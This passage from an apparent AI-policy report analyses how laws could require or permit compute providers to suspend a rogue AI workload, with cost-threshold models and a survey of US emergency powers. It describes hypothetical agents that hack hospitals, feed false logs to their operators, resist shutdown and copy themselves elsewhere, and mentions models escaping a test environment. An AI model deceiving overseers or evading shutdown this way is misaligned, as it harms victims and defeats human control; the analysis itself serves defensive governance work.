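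At step 4, a suspension duty could help if the operator is unwilling to suspend computing. A capability duty could help if the operator can't be reached, for example by requiring a staffed emergency line. Neither duty helps much if the operator's own systems are compromised, unless someone can still stop the machines by hand.

Officials would need to consider cutting the power only if the earlier steps had failed. According to Colgan and colleagues, those steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. These failures could easily occur together, since a capable system might cause several of them by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

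### An agent in a colocation center

In a hypothetical case from the white paper, a frontier developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

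Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself, and nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent has been sending it false logs.

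The colocation operator could still stop this agent by cutting power to the firm's machines. Suppose a hospital's security team traces the attack to the building and calls the operator. The operator can see that the customer has a verified billing record, but it can't look inside the customer's machines. It calls the firm, which checks its logs and sincerely reports that everything is normal.

Even with a safe harbor, the operator might not act, because its only evidence is a stranger's phone call. An order from an agency that had compared reports from several victims would help much more. The operator would then need to know only which machines to turn off, and could leave the judgment about the agent to officials with better evidence.

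### Cutting the power

If the operator refuses to act, officials might try to cut the electricity, but Colgan and colleagues concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law" and called a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". Grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues still considered the courts the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms won't act voluntarily.

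They identified five ways a power-shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the machines an agent is running on, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to carry out the order. Compute providers could often help find the machines, because their records show which ones each customer is using.

Backup power is a serious obstacle to shutting down data centers, which are built to keep running. Colgan and colleagues pointed to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. Quartz (2026) described how data centers in Fairfax County, Virginia, switched to backup generators all at once. US emergency powers over electricity can even encourage the use of backup power. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that during heat waves in 2026, the Department of Energy let grid operators direct large power users to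 run on their own generators. This relieves the grid without stopping any computing.

Some new sites will barely need the grid, so a utility will be able to cut off little of their electricity. The risk-analysis firm Occam Edge counted 12 projects that would get most of their power on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Several such projects have run into difficulties, so the capacity built may be much smaller. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines for new sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*.

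A sudden disconnection can also harm people unconnected to the AI system. When a very large user leaves the grid, power stations briefly produce more electricity than customers are using, which can disturb voltage and frequency over a wide area. In Fairfax County, the grid operator and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. 404 Media attributed flickering power in homes from Washington to Chicago to one data center disconnecting. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, discussed a loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-center demand in Virginia and called for updated reliability rules.

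Utilities can reduce demand more gently if they arrange it in advance. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, is expected to need about 3,200 megawatts, and Georgia Power could reduce that by up to 1,000 megawatts when the grid is strained, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). OpenAI wants its future agreements with utilities to specify how much demand a campus can shed, how fast, and for how long. An emergency suspension plan would need the same details. But the Georgia arrangement is meant for managing electricity demand, and even the full reduction would leave the campus with more than two-thirds of its power.

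These weaknesses are a good reason to put the duty on whoever controls the machines instead of on the electricity company. A cloud provider can switch off servers regardless of their power source, and can do so in stages to protect the grid. A colocation operator can cut power inside the building, after the point where the backup generators feed in.

### Copies on other machines

The hardest cases for a suspension law involve machines that the provider doesn't control. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). If one provider owns all the machines, one order can cover them. When copies run at several providers, a suspension duty helps only if it binds each of them and the orders arrive at about the same time.

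Colgan and colleagues acknowledged that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Stopping some copies might still give defenders time.

Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it. A dangerous system could therefore run at sites that are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have created it, and a law aimed at training clusters would miss many of them. California's SB 1047, for example, applied its cluster rules only to facilities with the equivalent of tens of thousands of top-end chips. An agent like the one in the Brown scenario might need only a small fraction of that.

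Lawmakers could address this by setting a lower threshold for the suspension duty than for the capability duty. It is reasonable to expect a small hosting company to switch off a customer's servers when ordered to, but harder to justify requiring it to hold regular shutdown exercises for an emergency it will probably never face.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't shut down the copies. A duty on providers would be more useful here than a duty on developers, because a provider can stop a copy on its machines no matter who trained the model. That duty wouldn't reach copies running on hardware users own. This gap is largest for models small enough to run on a desktop computer. It is smaller for the largest open models, because they need expensive servers that many users rent.

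Heim and colleagues proposed that the law count a developer that owns its data centers as its own provider. Such a law would help if the developer wanted to stop its system but hadn't prepared to. If the developer refused to stop it, officials would have to rely on penalties, a court order or physical intervention.

A national suspension law has limited reach over AI systems hosted abroad. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that AI systems can run on computing outside US jurisdiction, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. A duty on domestic providers can't compel a foreign company to stop its own machines. The duty could cover domestic cloud companies' overseas data centers, where they can often switch off servers remotely, but the host country might object. Governments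 would need agreements with one another to suspend computing run by foreign companies abroad.

### Providers with a stake in their customers

A provider may have financial reasons to keep a dangerous system running. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a campaigning website that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that it is hard to get companies to shut off a source of revenue. The argument is about AI developers, but it also applies to a compute provider that depends on one large customer.

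The conflict is worse when the provider is also the AI developer's partner or investor. Oracle's planned 2.5-gigawatt Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico is part of Stargate, its data-center venture with OpenAI. If OpenAI's models ran there and one had to be stopped, Oracle might have to halt work at a campus whose success depends heavily on OpenAI. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply it with computing, so a long suspension could cost them rental income and reduce the value of their stakes.

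A provider that competes with its customer may be tempted to suspend service unnecessarily. Google sells its own frontier models, so it could benefit if a serious incident took Anthropic offline for a week. But Google has also invested in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to keep Anthropic running, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which interest had influenced its decision. The customer could see even a good-faith suspension as sabotage, and a provider that expected this accusation might wait too long to act.

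If an independent agency made the decision, the provider couldn't spare a partner, and a rival would have less reason to suspect the provider's motives. A safe harbor leaves the decision with the provider, so it offers less protection against bias. A partial remedy would be to grant immunity only if the provider immediately sends its evidence to an agency, which could restore the service if the evidence was poor.

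### Would a mandate miss the real emergencies?

Critics doubt that a legal mandate would work even against systems it covers. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "very unlikely" that the government could use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act immediately to deal with cyber intrusions, and "far more likely" that officials would misuse the power or create new problems with it.

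The Hugging Face breach somewhat supports his point about speed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, but OpenAI detected unusual activity only on July 19 and then linked it to the breach, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. No shutdown power could have helped OpenAI stop agents it didn't know were misbehaving. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and, as Axios reported, is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such shutdowns could be much faster than waiting for a government order, but they would rely on OpenAI's own monitoring.

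Thierer was less convincing when he described the breach as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". Somebody had given the models a task, but the task did not include escaping their test environment or breaking into another company.

He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. This is a real risk if the law requires only a written plan or a certificate. The risk would be smaller if providers had to run timed shutdown tests and report the results, because customers and regulators could then see which providers shut down faster. He also objected that US law doesn't govern Chinese systems, but this objection is no stronger than the UK government's similar argument against a power to stop machines in Britain.

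Thierer's worry about abuse is harder to answer. Reason compared the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". Supporters abandoned that proposal partly over fears that it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. A power to suspend a named workload is less dangerous than a power over the whole internet, but much of the risk would depend on who could use it and how quickly a court could intervene.

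Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argued that because AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His office also cited a statement in which more than 1,100 AI company employees called for federal help building tools to "deliberately pace" AI development (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). The statement shows that people in the industry are worried, but not that a shutdown order would arrive in time.

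Toner gave the supporters a better reply, though she was discussing kill switches in general. She said no single switch would solve the problem, but emergency shutdowns at different layers could help with some of it. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, said in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" and recommended that companies control the agents within their own reach. A duty on providers would be closer to his recommendation than to a universal switch.

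Colgan and colleagues shared Thierer's doubts about how fast the government could act, but their criticism was that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This criticism applies less to the UK clause, with its shutdown equipment and regular exercises, than to a law that only lets an official issue an order. In the colocation case, the agent operates for several weeks before anyone could act against it. An order that took a day to arrive could still prevent a good deal of harm if the operator knew which machines to switch off and had practiced doing it.

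## Duties to suspend, permission to suspend, and mixtures of the two

A compute provider with an ambiguous alarm can err by halting a harmless workload or by leaving a dangerous one running. The law determines much of what each mistake costs the provider, and a simple model shows how strongly those costs can affect its decision.

Let D be the provider's cost for a mistaken suspension, and F its cost for failing to suspend in a real emergency. Let p be the provider's own estimate of the probability that the emergency is real. If the provider suspends, it pays D only when the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. If it does nothing, it pays F only when the alarm is true, so its expected cost is p × F. Suspending is cheaper when

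p × F > (1 − p) × D

Adding p × D to both sides gives p × (D + F) > D, so the provider suspends when

p > D / (D + F)

Only the ratio of the two costs affects this threshold. If D and F are equal, the provider suspends above 50%, whether each mistake costs it a thousand dollars or a billion.

### Four versions of the law

The dollar figures here are illustrative. With no special law, a mistaken suspension costs the provider $5 million, mostly in damages to the customer. Failing to suspend in a real emergency costs it $1 million, because victims would find it hard to sue successfully. Immunity cuts the cost of a mistaken suspension to $0.5 million rather than zero, because a statute can't easily remove lost fees and staff time. A penalty raises the cost of failing to suspend in a real emergency to $20 million.

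| Law | D | F | Provider suspends above | False alarms per real emergency at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special law | $5m | $1m | 83% | 0.2 |
| Immunity alone | $0.5m | $1m | 33% | 2 |
| Penalty alone | $5m | $20m | 20% | 4 |
| Immunity and penalty | $0.5m | $20m | 2.4% | 40 |

With no special law, the provider would keep running a system that it thought 80% likely to be attacking hospitals. Either immunity for suspending or a penalty for failing to suspend would lead it to suspend that system. With both, the provider would suspend a system it thought only 3% likely to be attacking, although 97 out of 100 such alarms would be false. A large cloud company could easily receive many alarms this weak, so combining immunity with a penalty carries the greatest risk of over-suspension.

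The penalty in the table applies when a provider misjudges an emergency, but a provider that disobeys an order owes a penalty whether or not the emergency is real. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, H.R. 9917 sets a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A provider that receives such an order compares the fine with the cost of complying, and its own estimate of p hardly matters. A duty to obey orders therefore gives providers little reason to suspend on their own weak suspicions, but it makes the quality of the official's judgment much more important.

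### The threshold society would want

The provider bears only some of the losses from either mistake. Let H be the public harm that a suspension would prevent in a real emergency, and L the total losses to everyone from a mistaken one. The same algebra gives a socially desirable threshold of L / (L + H). If a mistaken suspension costs $50 million in total and a justified one prevents $200 million of harm, the provider should suspend when the probability of a real emergency is above 20%. If a justified suspension prevents $2 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 2.4%, the same as under immunity and a penalty together. That combination is therefore excessive for an agent that steals modest sums from a few firms, but it could be about right for one that might disable a regional power grid.

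H includes only harm that the suspension would prevent. If copies on other machines can continue the attack, H is smaller and the threshold should be higher. Maldonado (2026) made a similar argument about government orders to developers in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. She wanted officials to show that a dangerous capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems before they restrict an American closed model.

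L can be much larger than the damages a provider would owe. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was responding to a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and reproducible on other models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it when it went offline. Maldonado also expected cautious buyers to spend more on backup suppliers afterwards. Nobody has put a reliable figure on the losses, but a cloud contract that excludes lost profits would have left users to bear most of them.

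Immunity reduces D but not L, because the customer still loses its computing and can no longer recover the loss from the provider. A legislature that wants the provider's threshold to match society's must set the ratio of D to F equal to the ratio of L to H. In the $200 million example, it could get a threshold of 20% either by leaving D at $5 million and setting the penalty F at $20 million, or by cutting D to $0.5 million and setting F at $2 million.

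### Reputation, investigation and partial measures

The model leaves out reputation, which can lower or raise a provider's threshold. A provider that kept a notorious system running might lose far more than $1 million in business, and fear of this would lower its threshold without any new law. But a mistaken suspension may also lead a customer to leave. If the provider would lose a developer worth $30 million in future profit, D is $30.5 million even with immunity, and with F at $1 million the threshold is 97%. This is a serious weakness of immunity, because some providers depend heavily on one or two frontier developers.

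The model also sets the provider's cost of a justified suspension at zero. But if the contract forbids suspension, the provider breaches it even when the alarm is true. If that breach costs the provider C, the threshold becomes D / (D + F − C). With no special law and C at $1 million, the threshold reaches 100%, and a provider that cared only about these costs would never suspend, however certain it was. C may well be small, since a court might award very little to a customer whose system was attacking third parties. But the provider's lawyers couldn't promise that during an emergency, particularly under a contract as restrictive as OpenAI's with CoreWeave.

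A provider can also investigate before it decides. Suppose it thinks an alarm is 10% likely to be real and could buy a quick, perfectly reliable check. Without the check, a provider facing only the penalty would do nothing and expect to lose $2 million, so it would pay up to $2 million for the check. If it also had immunity, it would instead suspend and expect to lose $450,000, so it would pay at most $450,000. Immunity therefore makes a provider more willing to suspend but less willing to pay to find out whether the alarm is real. The two ways of reaching a 20% threshold are also not equivalent, because larger stakes give the provider a stronger reason to investigate. They may also give it a stronger reason to turn frontier developers away.

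If an operator can throttle a workload instead of suspending it, the operator is justified in acting on weaker evidence, but a full suspension requires stronger evidence than it otherwise would. In the earlier example, a mistaken full suspension costs society $50 million and a justified one prevents $200 million of harm. If throttling costs only $5 million when the alarm is false and prevents half the harm when it is true, throttling is better than doing nothing once the probability that the alarm is true exceeds about 5%. Full suspension is better than throttling only when that probability exceeds 31%.

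Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly proposed matching the response to the kind of incident. For accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, he favored automatic circuit breakers that operators can reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. For a system that is working against its controllers, he favored deliberate, authorized escalation. At the extreme, this could mean shutting down power and production infrastructure and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. L would then be enormous, so the low threshold that suits a brief automatic pause would be reckless for such a shutdown. Gruetzemacher also argued for preparing society to withstand shutdowns, partly because officials would then be more willing to order them. In the model, this preparation reduces L and so lowers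 the threshold society would want.

### Arguments for a duty

Colgan and colleagues wrote that "commercial or legal concerns" might make a developer unwilling to stop its own system. A compute provider can have the same concerns, and immunity addresses only the legal ones. The main argument for a duty to suspend is that someone must be able to overrule a provider that is unwilling to act because it wants to keep the customer.

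Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) made the most developed legal case for such duties. He identified six places where someone could halt an AI agent, including the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the underlying model, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and stopping one can leave the rest of the system working. If a provider shuts down the agent's server, for example, someone or something may restart the program elsewhere. Perez therefore wanted the law to require each firm to maintain its ability to stop the system and to use it when ordered. None of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed covers compute providers directly, but his proposed orders would.

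He tested part of the argument on 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified under rules he set in advance. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, although in 340 of those somebody had a way to stop it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The pattern reversed among agents acting with little supervision, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

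The 340 cases are some evidence that permission alone is not enough, and the result for agents supports a capability duty. Neither finding applies straightforwardly to data centers. Most of the incidents involved harms such as deepfakes and biased classification, and only six of the 30 agents without a technical stop were software agents. The rest were mainly vehicles and robots. Perez also cautioned that the classification of a system's autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the data.

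He also used an escalator accident to show that people may not stop something even when anyone is free to do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. A cloud company should do better than passers-by because it has trained staff and an emergency line, but its staff can also assume that the developer, another provider or an agency will act first.

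Voluntary action is even harder to rely on when several companies must act together. Perez described how antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers cooperated voluntarily against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also argued that authorities may need to be able to shut down a data center rapidly when it hosts a rogue AI or when a malicious user is running a large cyberattack from it. Heim and colleagues noted that compute providers are already legally required to detect and report child sexual abuse material. But reporting a customer is a much smaller step than halting its business, so this precedent supports a duty to report better than a duty to suspend.

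### Arguments for permission

A provider that sees an attack in progress may be able to suspend computing within minutes, before any official has read the evidence. A safe harbor lets it do so without having to prove later that its contract allowed the suspension. The provider also remains free not to suspend when an alarm looks weak, since it may know that a suspicious burst of computing is a customer's scheduled test.

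A duty that depends on the provider's own judgment also gives the provider a strong reason to watch its customers more closely, since it could face a $20 million penalty for missing an emergency. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argued that US courts may treat a compute provider as an agent of the government if it has no independent purpose for monitoring customers' data. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches could then apply. Lu thought the Constitution does permit providers to report objective measurements, such as how much processing power a customer used. Some customers also encrypt their work so that the provider can't read it, and the provider would then be penalized for missing signs of an emergency in work it had promised not to look at.

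Lu's objection is weaker when a provider monitors network traffic for attacks, since the provider already has its own reasons to do that. The objection also has little force against a duty to obey an order that names the account, because the provider can carry out that order without inspecting anything.

Maldonado criticized compulsion on different grounds, objecting to orders issued without rules. She wrote that officials had presented their evidence against Fable 5 verbally and never published a standard for what had triggered the order or what ended it. She wanted Congress to create clear statutory authority, and she called for written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, an appeal, and targeted remedies before a global shutdown. Allowing time for a fix suits a known weakness in a model's safeguards much better than an agent that is already breaking into hospitals. Maldonado made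 an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

Writers on AI policy have proposed safe harbors mainly for developers, so the case for protecting compute providers rests largely on their incentives. Contracts could provide some of the same protection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposed that the parties to an AI agent's deployment agree in advance on notice periods and liquidated damages (a fixed sum owed for a breach). If a developer and its provider set damages so that a mistaken suspension cost the provider $0.5 million in total, the threshold would be 33%, as under statutory immunity. The developer would have little reason to agree unless it got a lower price or its insurer insisted.

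### Combining duties and permission

Perez's proposal combines a capability duty with a duty to obey orders, but it could still leave a provider exposed to liability if it suspends service in the hours before an order arrives. A legislature could let the provider suspend on its own evidence, with immunity, for, say, six hours while an agency decides whether to take over. If the agency issues an order, the provider would have to continue the suspension; otherwise, service would resume.

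This arrangement lets the provider act quickly without leaving it in charge for long, and it limits the losses from a mistake. Its weak point is the handover to the agency. Gruetzemacher warned that relaxing containment before removing the threat restores the original danger. If the agency is slow, the provider may have to restart a system that it still believes is attacking people, or continue the suspension without legal protection. A six-hour permission is therefore useful only if the agency has people on duty who can decide within that time.

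Another mixture requires the provider to be able to suspend a customer's computing and gives it immunity for doing so, but leaves the decision entirely to the provider. This would suit a legislature that does not trust officials with the power to order a shutdown. The provider would have to practice stopping one customer's machines without disturbing others, so a mistaken suspension should do less damage. But a provider that could stop the system in five minutes might still choose not to, for fear of losing a valuable customer.

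| Design | Who decides | Why the provider would act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor alone | Provider | Its own concern or interest | A reluctant provider can wait |
| Duty based on the provider's judgment | Provider | Penalty for missing an emergency | Over-suspension and pressure to monitor customers |
| Duty to obey orders | Official | Penalty for disobedience | No protection before the order |
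| Duty to obey orders, with a few hours' permission | Provider, then official | Immunity at first, then a penalty | A slow official may force a restart |
| Capability duty with immunity | Provider | Its own concern or interest | A well-prepared provider can still refuse |

A duty to obey suspension orders, combined with permission to suspend for a few hours without one, looks like the best of these designs for a fast-moving attack, provided that a capability duty accompanies it. This design relies on the provider's judgment only while nobody else is available, and penalizes the provider only after an official has taken responsibility. The case for it is weaker where the state has no competent agency to receive the alarm, and a capability duty with immunity may then be the most a legislature can usefully enact.

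### Conditions on protection

Legislatures rarely want to protect every suspension, because a provider could use one to sabotage a rival. They can attach conditions to immunity, but each condition restores some of the provider's legal risk. In the example, immunity removes $4.5 million of the $5 million that a mistaken suspension could cost the provider. If q is the chance that a court finds a condition unmet, the provider's expected cost is $0.5 million + q × $4.5 million.

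**Good faith** requires the provider to have honestly believed that suspension was necessary. An honest provider can meet this test fairly easily. If q is 5%, the threshold under immunity alone rises from 33% to 42%. The condition denies protection for deliberate sabotage if the customer can prove it, but it still protects a provider that sincerely panicked over very poor evidence.

**Reasonableness** requires evidence that would have persuaded a sensible operator. Courts would judge this with hindsight and, at first, without similar cases to guide them. If q is 30%, the threshold rises to 65%, and immunity loses most of its effect. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by listing evidence that always suffices, such as matching reports from two independent victims.

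The same condition is more valuable when the law also punishes failure to suspend. Suppose courts treat a suspension as reasonable whenever the evidence made an emergency at least 10% likely, and a missed emergency costs the provider $20 million. The provider suspends when the probability is at least 10%, because it has immunity. It doesn't suspend below 10%, because without immunity it would act only if the probability were at least 20%. The condition therefore raises the threshold for suspending from 2.4% to 10% and prevents the worst over-suspension.

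A prompt report to the customer and an agency costs money whether or not the alarm is true, but it also gives the agency the evidence it needs to end a mistaken suspension early. If the report costs $100,000, the threshold under immunity alone rises from 33% to 40%. If a provider lost all its protection by filing an hour late, its lawyers might advise against suspending. Removing protection only for the period after the deadline would still encourage punctuality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar bargain for companies that find their own violations through systematic audits. They could receive lighter penalties or immunity if they disclosed the problem promptly and corrected it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

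The "least restrictive step" condition protects a provider only if it chose the mildest measure likely to work. This makes throttling legally safer than full suspension, which lowers the threshold for throttling and raises it for suspension, broadly as the earlier example of partial measures recommends. However, throttling could be the wrong choice for a system that is resisting control, because the system might notice and copy itself elsewhere. The rule should also refer to the steps available to the particular provider, since a colocation operator may be able only to cut the network or the power.

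A provider's protection could also depend on the size of the loss. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considered how far to protect developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. One option was a full safe harbor. Another was a safe harbor only for smaller harms, for example property damage below $500 million. Above that limit, the developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A similar presumption for a provider that has suspended a customer would reduce q, because the customer would have to prove that the suspension was unreasonable. A cap with no protection above it would suit providers poorly, because the largest claims would come from frontier developers, the customers a provider already has most reason to fear suspending.

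## Who may issue the order

Operators can have a duty to obey suspension orders only if an official can lawfully issue them. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in late 2026. No federal statute specifically authorized anyone to halt a dangerous AI system running on rented computers, so officials would have to rely on powers that Congress wrote for sanctions, exports, war production or telephone lines.

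### What US officials could order today

| Power | Trigger | What it could stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | Dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | A US developer's system with no foreign link |
| Commerce Department, Executive Order 13984 | Foreigners using US cloud services for "malicious cyber-enabled activities" | Foreign customers' accounts | US customers, and it needs final rules first |
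| Commerce Department, export controls | A license requirement, which Commerce can impose by letter | Foreign access to controlled chips, software and technology | Americans using American machines |
| President, Defense Production Act | Action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Work that loses its machines to a priority order | No clear power to order a halt |
| President, section 706 of the Communications Act | For wired networks, a proclaimed "state or threat of war" | Communications facilities | Peacetime, and probably the servers themselves |
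| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directives | A "substantial threat to the information security of an agency" | Systems that hold federal agencies' information | Everyone else's systems |
| Federal court, by injunction | A lawsuit and, for the fastest orders, "immediate and irreparable injury" | Whatever the order names | Somebody has to sue and persuade a judge |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the statute behind most US sanctions. If a company in Shenzhen rented servers from AWS and used them to run an agent that attacked hospitals, the President could order AWS to freeze the account under IEEPA. The statute lets the President block property while an investigation is still under way, which is close to an emergency suspension. IEEPA also protects companies that comply in good faith.

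The President's power under IEEPA is much less useful against a system that an American developer has lost control of in an American data center. Government lawyers could point to foreign investors in the developer or to copies running abroad, but a court might not accept that the threat came largely from outside the country. IEEPA also doesn't let the President regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 Commerce used the statute to forbid US companies from hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and two federal courts blocked the ban partly because of this exception. A developer could make the same argument about a model's output, though the argument would seem weak if the output was malicious code.

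The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held by six votes to three that the statute did not let President Trump impose tariffs (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). The President's lawyers had relied on his power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that the statute's list of powers, which includes blocking, compelling and prohibiting, does not mention tariffs or duties (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

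Halting a foreign customer's workload counts as blocking or prohibiting, so the ruling probably leaves that power intact, but it makes inventive uses riskier. In a part of his opinion that the three Democratic appointees did not join, Roberts also suggested that courts should be skeptical when a President uses a claimed emergency to take over Congress's powers. An order to stop a purely domestic workload because some of the victims are foreign would invite that skepticism.

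A provider that receives a legally doubtful order may not get quick relief from the courts. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Commerce and its export rules

One of the Commerce Department's two sources of authority over cloud companies is Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order allows "special measures", under which Commerce could forbid or restrict cloud accounts belonging to particular foreign persons, or to customers in a particular foreign jurisdiction, after finding that they use US cloud services for cyberattacks. But Commerce cannot impose these measures until 180 days after it issues final rules on identifying foreign cloud customers. It proposed such rules in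 January 2024. Even with final rules, Commerce would first have to consult several other departments, so the process is better suited to persistent abuse by foreign customers than to an AI system that must be stopped the same day.

The government can act faster under the export rules. In June 2026, Commerce placed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under the Export Administration Regulations, according to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026). These regulations can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The directive therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. It reached Anthropic late on a Friday, and the company complied the same day.

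That is quick enough for an emergency, but the directive stopped the models completely only because Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality. A developer with good identity checks could have kept serving Americans, and a runaway agent may have no users to exclude. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

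In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied its export rules directly to data-center operators. The new rule covers foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule applies to whoever holds the hardware, even an operator that did not import it, and makes no exception for American-owned data centers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already in place can be covered if the operator starts using them for such a customer.

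The bureau can also impose the requirement by informing a particular company that certain items present an unacceptable risk of reaching such a data center. This letter is the closest equivalent in current US law to a suspension order addressed to a compute provider, since a provider without a license would have to stop. However, it does not cover US customers using US machines.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. The bureau used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change this. Congress never passed the bill, but the bureau issued the rule anyway. The law firm WilmerHale doubted whether existing law supports all of the rule.

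### War powers, agency directives and courts

The Defense Production Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. He could order a cloud company to give the Pentagon priority use of its chips, but the company would have to stop a developer's workload only if it had no other chips free. This would be a roundabout use of a law designed to get things made. The power to allocate facilities might support a more direct order, though a court could easily find that reading strained. Congress grants these powers for limited periods, so a provider's lawyers would have to check that they hadn't lapsed.

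Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close wired communications facilities in wartime or under a threat of war. The President can close radio stations and some other transmitters in a lesser emergency, such as a "public peril or disaster". In wartime, the President could probably order a carrier to cut the cables to a data center. The act's definition of wire communication includes facilities incidental to transmission, which might cover the building's network equipment but could hardly cover the chips that run a model.

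Emergency directives from CISA, which is part of DHS, bind only federal agencies, although CISA otherwise seems a natural choice to issue the order. A directive can cover systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. If a cloud company hosted an agency's AI agent and the agent began corrupting government files, a directive could require the agency to shut it down or tell the cloud company to do so. The directive would not affect the company's commercial customers. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI security did not fill this gap. It set up a voluntary testing framework and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

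The courts are the remaining option. A victim of an attack could sue under the federal computer-crime statute, and a judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. An injunction also binds people who knowingly act together with the party it names, so an injunction against a developer might bind a provider that received notice and kept the machines running.

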